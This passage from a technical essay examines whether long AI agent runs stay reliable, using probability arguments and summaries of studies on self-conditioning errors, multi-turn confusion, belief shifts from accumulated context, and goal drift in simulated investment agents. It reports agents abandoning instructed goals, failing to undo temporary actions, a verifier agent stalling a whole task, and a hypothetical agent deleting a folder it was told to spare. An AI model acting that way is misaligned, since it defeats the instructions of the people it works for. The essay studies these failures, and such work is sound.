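No fixed window can separate those cases, because the relevant text is at a different distance at each step. In Yang and colleagues' terms, each step would need an observation function that returned exactly the relevant text, and finding that text is often a large part of the task. Their recursive model avoided this problem because special markers in the trace showed where each subproblem began and ended.

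Without invariance, an agent that behaves well on a window in one run may behave badly on the same window in another, so testers have to vary the history as well. For the clean-up command, they could keep the last 4,000 tokens fixed and try three earlier histories of equal length: one with the ban, one without it, and one in which the user imposes the ban and later lifts it. The agent should spare "archive" in the first run, and any differences between the other two would show how much a withdrawn instruction still influences the agent.

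## Whether familiar steps make a familiar whole

Suppose premises 1 and 2 were true, despite the evidence against premise 2. Every window of a trajectory would resemble training text, and the model's output would depend only on the window. Premise 3 adds that a run of such steps is in-distribution as a whole. This infers a property of the whole from a property of its parts, which is valid for some properties and invalid for others.

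### When a property passes from parts to whole

If every part of a chair is white, the chair is white. But a chair made of light parts may be heavy, and one made of strong parts may collapse if they are badly joined. The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch scholars of argumentation, give two conditions for a sound inference from parts to whole. The property has to be absolute, unlike "light", which means something different for a chair leg and a chair. It also has to be independent of structure, so that it doesn't matter how the parts fit together.

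Some properties of trajectories meet both conditions. If the word "archive" appears in none of the windows, it does not appear in the trajectory. Being in-distribution meets neither. It is relative to a body of training text, and a difference from that text too small to notice in 100 tokens can be obvious in 10,000. It also depends on structure. Shuffling the paragraphs of a news report leaves nearly all of its short windows intact, but the report no longer makes sense.

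There is one important case in which matching windows do guarantee a matching whole. Suppose that in some source of text each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=p(x_1,\dots,x_k)\prod_{t=k+1}^{T}\frac{p(x_{t-k},\dots,x_t)}{p(x_{t-k},\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

Each term on the right-hand side involves at most $k+1$ tokens. So if two such sources give every window of $k+1$ tokens the same probability at every position, they give every whole text the same probability.

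An advocate of the local-window argument could use this to prove premise 3, but the proof requires both the model and the training text to have a short memory. The model is assumed to in premise 2, but the training text contains long-range dependencies, even if they affect only a percent or two of tokens.

### Identical windows, different wholes

The sharpest counterexample uses strings of zeros and ones. One source picks at random among all strings of length $T$ that contain an even number of ones, and another picks among those with an odd number. For $T=3$ the strings are:

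| Even number of ones | Odd number of ones |
|---|---|
| 000 | 001 |
| 011 | 010 |
| 101 | 100 |
| 110 | 111 |

In both columns, the first two bits take each of the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once, and so do the last two. Someone who sees only two neighboring bits therefore learns nothing about which source produced the string.

The same is true at any length. If we fix any $T-1$ bits, one value of the remaining bit makes the number of ones even and the other makes it odd, so each pattern completes to exactly one string in each set. Each set contains $2^{T-1}$ equally likely strings, so the pattern has probability $1/2^{T-1}$ under both sources. Shorter windows also match, because their probabilities are sums over the longer patterns that contain them. Every window of up to $T-1$ bits in an odd string is therefore in-distribution for the even source, although the even source can never produce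 the whole string.

The first $T-1$ bits are coin flips under either source, and only the last one depends on the rest. A predictor whose memory leaves out even one earlier bit has to guess the last one, which adds $\ln 2$ nats to its loss. Averaged over the string, that is only $\ln 2/T$ nats per bit, so the short-memory theorem permits it. But half the strings such a predictor generates belong to the wrong set.

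Agents can meet problems with this structure. Suppose a command toggles a lock on the "archive" folder, and an agent has run it many times over a long session. The folder is locked only after an odd number of toggles. Each toggle looks the same in the log, and a reader who misses one cannot tell whether the folder is locked.

An advocate of the local-window argument can fairly object that few texts depend on an exact count, and that a sensible agent would check the lock. The parity example proves that familiar windows cannot guarantee a familiar whole, but it does not show how often they produce an unfamiliar one in practice. Checking the lock works because it brings a fact about the whole history into the recent window, where the agent can use it.

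In 1948, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave an example of how a statistical process could approximate English. He constructed text in which each word followed the previous one about as often as it does in real writing. He opened a book at random and chose a word, then read on another page until that word appeared and copied down the word after it. He repeated this with each new word.

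Every pair of neighboring words in the result comes from a real book. Shannon considered the ten-word stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this" quite reasonable, but the whole passage has no subject and makes no point. Shannon also observed that such samples hold together over about twice the range used to construct them. This mildly supports the advocate's case, since it shows that text can be coherent somewhat beyond the window that produced it. But a modern model with a window of a few thousand tokens would need to stay coherent over much more than twice that window to cover a run of 200,000.

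### Small differences add up

Exact matches are too much to expect of a language model. A more realistic version of premise 3 would say that if each step is close to the training distribution, the whole is close too. KL divergence makes it possible to test this. Let $P$ be the distribution of real text and $Q$ the model's. The probability of a text is a product of steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each step:

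$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. If every step matches exactly given the full context, every term is zero, so the whole text matches too. Premise 3 is true in that strict sense. But the local-window argument establishes at most that steps are approximately right given only a window of that context.

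Suppose the model is off by 0.001 nats per token, which is a very small error. The expected log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the length of the text:

| Length in tokens | Total divergence in nats | Typical likelihood ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 200,000 | 200 | $7\times10^{86}$ |

The ratio in the last column is a geometric mean that compares a real text's probability under its true source with its probability under the model. A 100-token window gives a reader almost no evidence about which of the two wrote it, but if the differences are spread fairly evenly, 10,000 tokens are normally enough to tell. Each part of a text can therefore be familiar when the whole is not, just as each part of the chair can be light when the whole chair is not.

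The total also limits how much any property of the text can differ between the two sources. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For a property that a text either has or lacks, it implies that

$$|P(\text{property})-Q(\text{property})|\le\sqrt{2\,D(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

With an error of 0.001 nats per token, the two probabilities can differ by at most 45 percentage points over 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, this form of the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. A small error per token therefore cannot by itself guarantee that an event, such as the agent deleting the only copy of some records, is rare in long runs.

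However, a large divergence is not necessarily bad. Suppose one writer uses "but" 60% of the time and "however" 40% of the time, while another has the opposite habit. Each choice contributes about 0.08 nats, so one choice every 81 tokens gives an average of 0.001 nats per token. Over 10,000 tokens the total is 10 nats, yet nobody would be worse off for reading either writer. The same total could also come from a single step at which the model gives the right token a probability of only 1 in 22,000. We therefore can't tell from the total whether it came from over a hundred harmless choices of style or one disastrous decision. An advocate is right that being out of distribution as a whole doesn't make a trajectory dangerous, but by the same reasoning, staying close to the distribution at every step doesn't make it safe.

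### When a model reads its own output

The chain rule measures the model on text from the true source. But an agent writes much of its own context, so a mistake changes the input to later steps. Researchers have long studied this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound and that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

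A system might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver, who keeps the car near the middle of the lane. If the system steers slightly wrong, the car moves toward the edge of the road, where the recordings offer little guidance, so further mistakes become more likely.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the system makes a mistake in a situation from the expert's own runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake. In the worst case the mistake ruins every remaining step, at a cost of up to $T$. The expected cost $J$ of the learned behavior $\pi$ therefore satisfies

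$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's behavior. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the system would make about one mistake if it always stayed in the expert's situations. The bound allows an extra cost of 10,000, enough to ruin the whole run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. They cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs and can expect to make

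$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

mistakes. A running version of the parity problem gives exactly this formula. At each step the model reads a new bit and its own previous answer, and writes whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The rule is to switch the answer after a one and keep it after a zero. Suppose the model misapplies this rule once in a thousand steps:

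| Steps | Expected mistakes if each previous answer is correct | Expected mistakes if the model reads its own answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

After one slip, the model applies the rule correctly to a wrong answer and gets another wrong answer. This continues until a second slip happens to reverse the first. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 999 follow the rule, yet over a quarter of the answers are wrong. A window that starts after the slip contains no error a reader could find. Premise 1 stays true throughout this example even though the whole goes wrong, whereas in the driving example premise 1 eventually fails because the situations become unfamiliar.

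Quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and Bagnell's result uses the error rate in the expert's situations, but a developer can also measure and reduce the error rate in the situations that the system itself creates. If that rate is $\varepsilon$, Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back to a normal situation within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the total grows only in proportion to length. With $u=5$, the example of 10,000 steps has an extra cost of at most 5.

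For a coding agent, $u$ is small when a test quickly exposes a bad edit and the agent can undo it. It is large when the agent deletes the only copy of a set of records, because no later action can restore them. Whether mistakes compound therefore depends as much on the environment as on the model. A run can include an irreversible step even if almost all its other steps are recoverable.

DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, trains a system on the situations its own actions lead to. The system acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the next round of training includes those labels. They tested it on a racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting recognition. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs serves a similar purpose but uses scores instead of an expert's labels. Such training is a better reason to trust a long run than the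 familiarity of its windows, if the training runs were long enough to contain the same kinds of mistakes.

### A guarantee that does not weaken with length

A theorem from 2024 gives the optimist much more. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for language models. A learner chooses the model, from a set $\Pi$, that gives the highest probability to $n$ complete training texts. If the true distribution is one of the models in the set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

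$$D_H^2(\hat P,P)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the set, $\hat P$ and $P$ are the learned and true distributions over whole texts, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the learned model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the true source's.

The length of the texts does not appear in the bound. With a million training texts, $e^{1000}$ candidate models and $\delta=0.01$, $D_H$ is at most about 0.045, whether each text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Real models have far too many parameters for this calculation to be informative, but it shows that errors need not compound just because a model generates one token at a time.

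This is compatible with the quadratic bound because the two results make different assumptions. The quadratic bound gives the worst-case total error for a fixed error rate per step. In the newer theorem, longer training texts also provide more tokens to learn from. If the same parameters apply at every position, the error per token can shrink as the texts get longer, which limits the total error.

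The guarantee's conditions matter for premise 3. The learner trains on complete texts from the same source and of the same length as those it will generate, and one of its candidate models is exactly right. Because the guarantee depends on training with full-length texts, it does not cover a run ten times longer than any in training, even if every window of that run is familiar.

The theorem also fails if none of the candidate models is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the best candidate can have a squared Hellinger distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth, while ordinary next-token training selects one whose squared distance is, up to a constant factor, at least

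$$\min(1,\varepsilon^2T).$$

If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, this lower bound stops being small at around 10,000 tokens. In one of their examples of a set with no correct model, the source depends on the full history but the learner's models do not. Language models would fit this example if premise 2 were true, because they would ignore long-range dependencies in real text. Premise 2 therefore rules out a condition that the best available theorem for premise 3 requires.

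Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better training method could avoid the problem. A known statistical method can in principle keep the error within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any length, but it requires an impractical form of optimization. Any method that minimizes a sum of losses over individual tokens can still have an error factor that grows in proportion to length. For a simple class of models, the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. These are worst-case results and don't establish how much error ordinary language models accumulate.

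### Entropy in generated text

Researchers can look for accumulated error by measuring how uncertain a model becomes as it writes. At each step, the model's entropy is the average surprisal of its own next token, and its log loss is the average surprisal it assigns to the next token of human text. If the model wrote text just like the text it learned from, the two would be equal at every step.

In 2019, Braverman and colleagues found that language models had much higher perplexity on their own long generations than on human text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own generations. Three other models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The researchers also proved that, for a text of $T$ tokens, an average error of about $1/T$ nats per token is in the worst case already too large to give any control over the entropy of the generated text.

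Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with four families of newer models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem. They also included the story prompt or programming problem where there was one. The model continued for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from one position to the next, but entropy per step kept rising in the models' own text. The most uncertain passages were incoherent, while the least uncertain were repetitive or copied from training data.

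Larger models did little better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and log loss and found an exponent of about −0.05 for the two prose collections and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model ten times larger has an 11% smaller gap on prose and a 50% smaller gap on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, or reductions of 26% and 55%.

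They propose a simple explanation. Suppose a model has seen some tokens only once in training, and generating one of them derails everything that follows. If this happens with a small probability $q$ at each step, and derailed text has $C$ more nats of entropy per token, the average entropy at step $t$ is roughly

$$H_t\approx H_0+qCt.$$

The extra entropy over a whole text then grows with the square of its length, as in the imitation-learning bound. More training data lowers $q$ but also introduces new rare items, so how quickly $q$ falls depends on how common rare items are. If a token of rank $r$ has frequency proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, then $q$ is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$ for $m$ training tokens. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so $q$ hardly falls. For the code data, $\alpha$ is 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. This agreement is suggestive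 at best, because there are only three collections of text.

The better result for code helps the advocate's case, because coding is a large part of what agents do. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, also helps. It lowered entropy in the experiments, and in the largest Qwen2.5 models it lowered it too far, to below log loss. That pattern did not hold in every model family. Lowering the temperature also reduced entropy. Both changes made the models worse at predicting human text, which Cao and colleagues treat as a loss of diversity.

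This explains how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though the underlying models drift. It does not show that the resulting text is familiar as a whole. Entropy is a single average, and a model can get it right for the wrong reasons. Braverman and colleagues point out that a model which ignores all context and draws each word by its overall frequency has no drift in entropy, though its text is nonsense.

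Cao and colleagues also prove that a model can in principle correct the drift without getting worse at predicting human text. The correction changes each candidate token's probability according to how much uncertainty would follow if the model chose it. A locally plausible token becomes less likely if it tends to lead to incoherent text later. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. The result still matters here because the correction depends on how a token affects the rest of the text, which the preceding window may not reveal.

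The experiments covered continuations of 1,024 tokens, about one two-hundredth the length of the coding agent's run. Entropy might level off at greater lengths or keep rising. An agent's context also includes tool results, which the model did not write and which may correct its errors. But an agent can act on a mistake before any correction arrives. Average entropy could also easily miss self-conditioning, in which earlier outputs make similar ones more likely.

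### New results from familiar steps

Premise 3 fails, but long chains of familiar steps may still usually work. Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman studied a case in which they do in *Why think step by step?* (2023). They trained small language models on data about sets of related variables, where each example showed only a few variables that directly influence one another. When asked about pairs of variables that had never appeared together, the models estimated the relation more accurately if they first worked through the variables in between.

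Suppose some training texts connect heavy rain with a high river, and others connect a high river with a closed footbridge, but none mentions both the rain and the bridge. If $A$ stands for rain, $B$ for the state of the river and $C$ for a closed bridge, a model can combine what it knows:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_b P(C\mid B=b)\,P(B=b\mid A).$$

If the river is high in 90% of cases after heavy rain, and the bridge closes 80% of the time when the river is high and 10% of the time otherwise, the probability that the bridge is closed after heavy rain is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$. A model that answers directly has seen no examples of heavy rain and the bridge's status together, and may fall back on how often the bridge is closed in general. Considering the river's level first is an ordinary step, but it leads to a correct conclusion that no training text contains.

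The calculation works because rain affects the bridge only through the river. If the council also closes the bridge when rain makes the planks slippery, the calculation leaves out that effect, even if every step is familiar. Prystawski and colleagues likewise found that intermediate steps helped only when the training examples grouped variables that depend on one another.

Reliability also matters. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. An agent can improve these odds by checking its intermediate results, for example by running a test after each edit.

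Mathematical proofs show when a property of the steps reliably carries over to the whole. If every line of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines, the whole proof is valid, even if it is thousands of lines long and unlike any earlier proof. But line 5,000 may rely on line 12. Checking it then requires both line 12 and the rule of inference, and the few lines just before line 5,000 may contain neither. Valid steps make a valid proof because each step has the right relation to whatever it depends on, however far back that is. A step can resemble steps in other proofs without following from the earlier lines of its own.

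## How earlier mistakes, positions and instructions change later behavior

A commitment is anything earlier in a trajectory that binds or biases later steps, such as an instruction, a promise, a guess or a mistake. In a sound proof, an early line affects a later one exactly as much as the logic requires, but in a long agent run, earlier text often has too much or too little effect. For example, a mistake can keep influencing an agent after it should have stopped mattering, or an instruction that still applies can lose its influence.

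An old mistake that changes what an agent does next counts against premise 2. If an instruction no longer affects what the agent does, premise 2 may hold but premise 4 fails, as when the coding agent deletes "archive" despite the ban. None of the following studies changes only the older text while keeping the length and the recent window fixed, but some come close.

### Errors that make more errors likely

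In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 40 and the user gives "river", which is paired with 23, the correct reply is 63.

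The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model got every turn right with the same probability $p$, it would have an even chance of completing

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns without a mistake, which is 69 turns when $p$ is 99%. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below an even chance within 15 turns. The models were also almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when these were separate tasks. The difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

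Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. So the models were making new errors more often, not just carrying an old error forward as in the parity example.

The loss of accuracy might come from the length of the conversation alone or from the models' earlier errors. To find out, the researchers wrote the model's side of the conversation themselves, in the usual format, and chose what share of the answers would be wrong. If the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 is due to length. Accuracy did drop somewhat in that case, but it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

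Increasing model size fixed the length problem but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but lost accuracy as the errors in their history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in their context. Larger models are better at producing likely continuations, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a long list of wrong answers.

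A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model makes an error with probability $a$ after a clean history, and that this probability rises by $b$ times the share of earlier turns that were wrong. In the long run, the share of wrong turns $f$ settles where

$$f=a+bf,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 1%, the long-run error rate is 2% when $b$ is 0.5 and 10% when $b$ is 0.9. These values of $b$ are illustrative. A developer who tests a model only on clean histories measures $a$, and so could overestimate the model's reliability late in a run.

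Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task, may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The program also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may process each new turn more independently. Self-conditioning remained when the researchers prompted models without this reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals didn't solve the problem either, partly because the checks used up the context and partly because the models made mistakes in them.

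This experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of length, because two histories of the same length can differ only in their answers. But a higher error rate also puts more errors in the last few turns, so the effects of old and recent errors are mixed together. A hundred turns probably fill only a few thousand tokens, so the whole history could fit inside a large window. A sharper test would keep the last twenty turns correct and vary the errors in the first eighty.

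However, the errors are hard to spot locally. A reader without the dictionary would see little difference between right and wrong totals in a stretch of words and totals, unless a word recurred and changed the total by a different amount.

Gemma 3 12B did better when it could read fewer recent turns, as did the agents in Wan and colleagues' games after someone cleared their history. A shorter window works in Gemma's task because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. Sinha and colleagues note that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies.

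They also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These figures are rough because the researchers relied on written comments about each failure, and which steps in such tasks were wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

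### Guesses made too early in a conversation

An early guess can do similar damage in an ordinary chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took problems that normally fit in one message and revealed them piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact per message. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours instead of the correct five.

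The study covered 600 problems in six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. It tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations with a simulated user. Every model did worse on every task when the user gave the problem in pieces over several messages, and performance fell by 39% on average. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause.

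Length is probably not a cause either. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a problem into two messages produced the effect, and splitting it into as many as eight did not make the effect much worse.

The models' own early answers seem to matter more. In programming and mathematics, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may tend to answer early on problems that are hard for other reasons. But on three of the four tasks with length measurements, answers also grew with each attempt, and the final ones tended to be 20 to 300% longer than answers to the same problems given in a single message. The models apparently kept adding to old attempts when they should have discarded them.

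Small differences early in a conversation also had large effects later. Even with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap between good and bad conversations about the same problem stayed around 30 points.

The study's two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others. Reasoning may help more in the running-total task because each turn states exactly what the model has to add, while in a conversation the model has to work out which of its earlier assumptions a new fact overrules. The reasoning models also wrote responses that were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

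The most useful comparison for premise 2 comes from a test in which the user repeated the earlier information. On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

| How the user gave the problem | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| One message, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, then a message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |
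| Piece by piece, with each message restating everything so far | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A final message that restates everything contains the same problem as the list, so if the window is only that message, premise 2 predicts equal scores. But GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the restatement followed a conversation than when it was given the list, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. This comparison nearly holds the recent window fixed, but the context was longer after a conversation, and a window of several thousand tokens would include much of that conversation.

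One result supports the local-window argument. When the user revealed a German document two sentences at a time and asked for an English translation, neither model did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. Laban and Hayashi think this is because translation can mostly proceed sentence by sentence. So a conversation need not hurt performance on a task that divides into local pieces. Problems arise when a new fact changes the whole solution and the model is still working from an old solution.

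### Changed views after debate and reading

Earlier text can also change a model's opinions and choices, even if the model has made no mistake. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measures this by asking a model the same question before and after one of four tasks that add text to its context. The tasks are debating another model, facing another model's attempts to persuade it, reading long texts in full, and doing its own research.

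The questions for debate and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer, while those for reading and research were about political issues such as gun control. The researchers also tested behavior by giving the model a task in which each action implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed.

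| Model | Stated view after debate | Behavior after debate | Stated view after reading | Behavior after reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

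Persuasion had an even larger effect on GPT-5, whose stated view changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on relevant facts. Its own research changed its stated view in only 1.7% of cases, perhaps because research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries. Stated views and behavior often changed by different amounts. In the persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing in later ones. A developer who only asked a model for its opinion could therefore miss a growing change in its behavior.

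Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a good argument should affect an answer. It is more worrying if an assistant reads a political book for one task and then acts differently on another task.

The models are asked the question first with nothing before it and then after a long text, so the length, the content and the most recent passage all change. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of distant text. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because after full reading the models' stated views moved in the political direction of the material. The effect of conservative texts grew as the amount read rose from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive texts a shift usually came early or not at all.

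In a follow-up test, the researchers masked up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and political questions, Grok 4's views shifted in 90% of cases both with the full text and with 200 sentences masked. The shift seems to come from the text's general framing rather than any single passage, though a measure of similar meaning can miss sentences that matter for other reasons.

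### How agents drift from their instructions

In the studies so far, earlier text had too much influence, but an instruction can also have too little. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, through unproductive actions that "might be locally reasonable". In one of its examples, an agent assigned to verify answers puts so much weight on certainty that it holds up the whole task.

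*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context, tells an agent to manage a portfolio either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The two goals call for different stocks. In each simulated quarter, the agent reads about prices and news, then buys and sells. Buying a profitable stock looks like ordinary work for a fund manager, so whether it is a mistake depends on the goal in the system prompt.

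The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent puts into the right stocks when its goal is challenged, compared with runs without a challenge. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. In one kind of run, investor emails and news articles favor the other goal but contain no order to change. With a plain statement of the profit goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one. The wording of a distant instruction therefore had a large effect on how well the agent kept following it.

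In a harder test, the agent has to seek profits for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary step toward reducing emissions, then notice that this phase is over and return to its main goal. Even with the stronger prompt, all four models drifted to some degree, and more so after longer temporary phases. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs. But in the longest runs with investors pressing for profit, it often failed to sell the stocks it had bought during the temporary phase, and its score for this kind of inaction was 0.72. Arike and colleagues' statement that it held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens therefore fits its purchases better than its sales.

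Replacing the temporary phase with a single repeated token, which left the system prompt just as far back, greatly reduced drift for nearly all models. The prompt's distance alone therefore does not explain the drift. Clearing the context at the end of the temporary phase, while keeping the portfolio and the system prompt, stopped drift from increasing with the length of that phase, so the growing complexity of the portfolio was not responsible either.

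The remaining possible cause is the agent's own record of seeking profits. In another test, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, and the agents did worse as the number of strings grew. The models this affected most also tended to drift most in the original test, which suggests drift comes from matching the pattern of earlier replies. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

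If this explanation is right, the instruction loses influence to other text in the context rather than simply fading. The agent's old actions keep too much influence while the instruction has too little. This fits the measurements by Wan and colleagues, in which attention to an agent's earlier replies grew during a run and attention to its instructions shrank.

The temporary phases come close to holding the recent window fixed, though no test in the study kept it the same word for word. A phase of 2 quarters takes about 3,000 tokens and a phase of 32 takes about 39,000. In both, the last 3,000 tokens before the switch show an agent seeking profits for two quarters. For a window of that size, premise 2 implies that the agents should behave alike after either phase, but most drifted more after the longer one. The tests with the repeated token and the cleared context make distance and portfolio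 size unlikely explanations. This is probably the best evidence among these studies that older text changes behavior when the recent text is of the same kind.

### Whether newer models still drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models showed essentially no drift when investors and news articles pushed against the profit goal for 30 quarters. GPT-4o-mini, also tested, did drift.

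This is an improvement, but its size is uncertain because Menon and colleagues used an especially explicit system prompt, and a forceful prompt had already removed most of the drift from older models in this kind of run. The newer models also had more difficulty returning to their main goal after a temporary one. Most returned with little drift, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were notable exceptions.

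Newer models drifted much more when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. The researchers took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters and let each newer model continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited run contained a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept stocks they should have sold, the same kind of inaction that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown.

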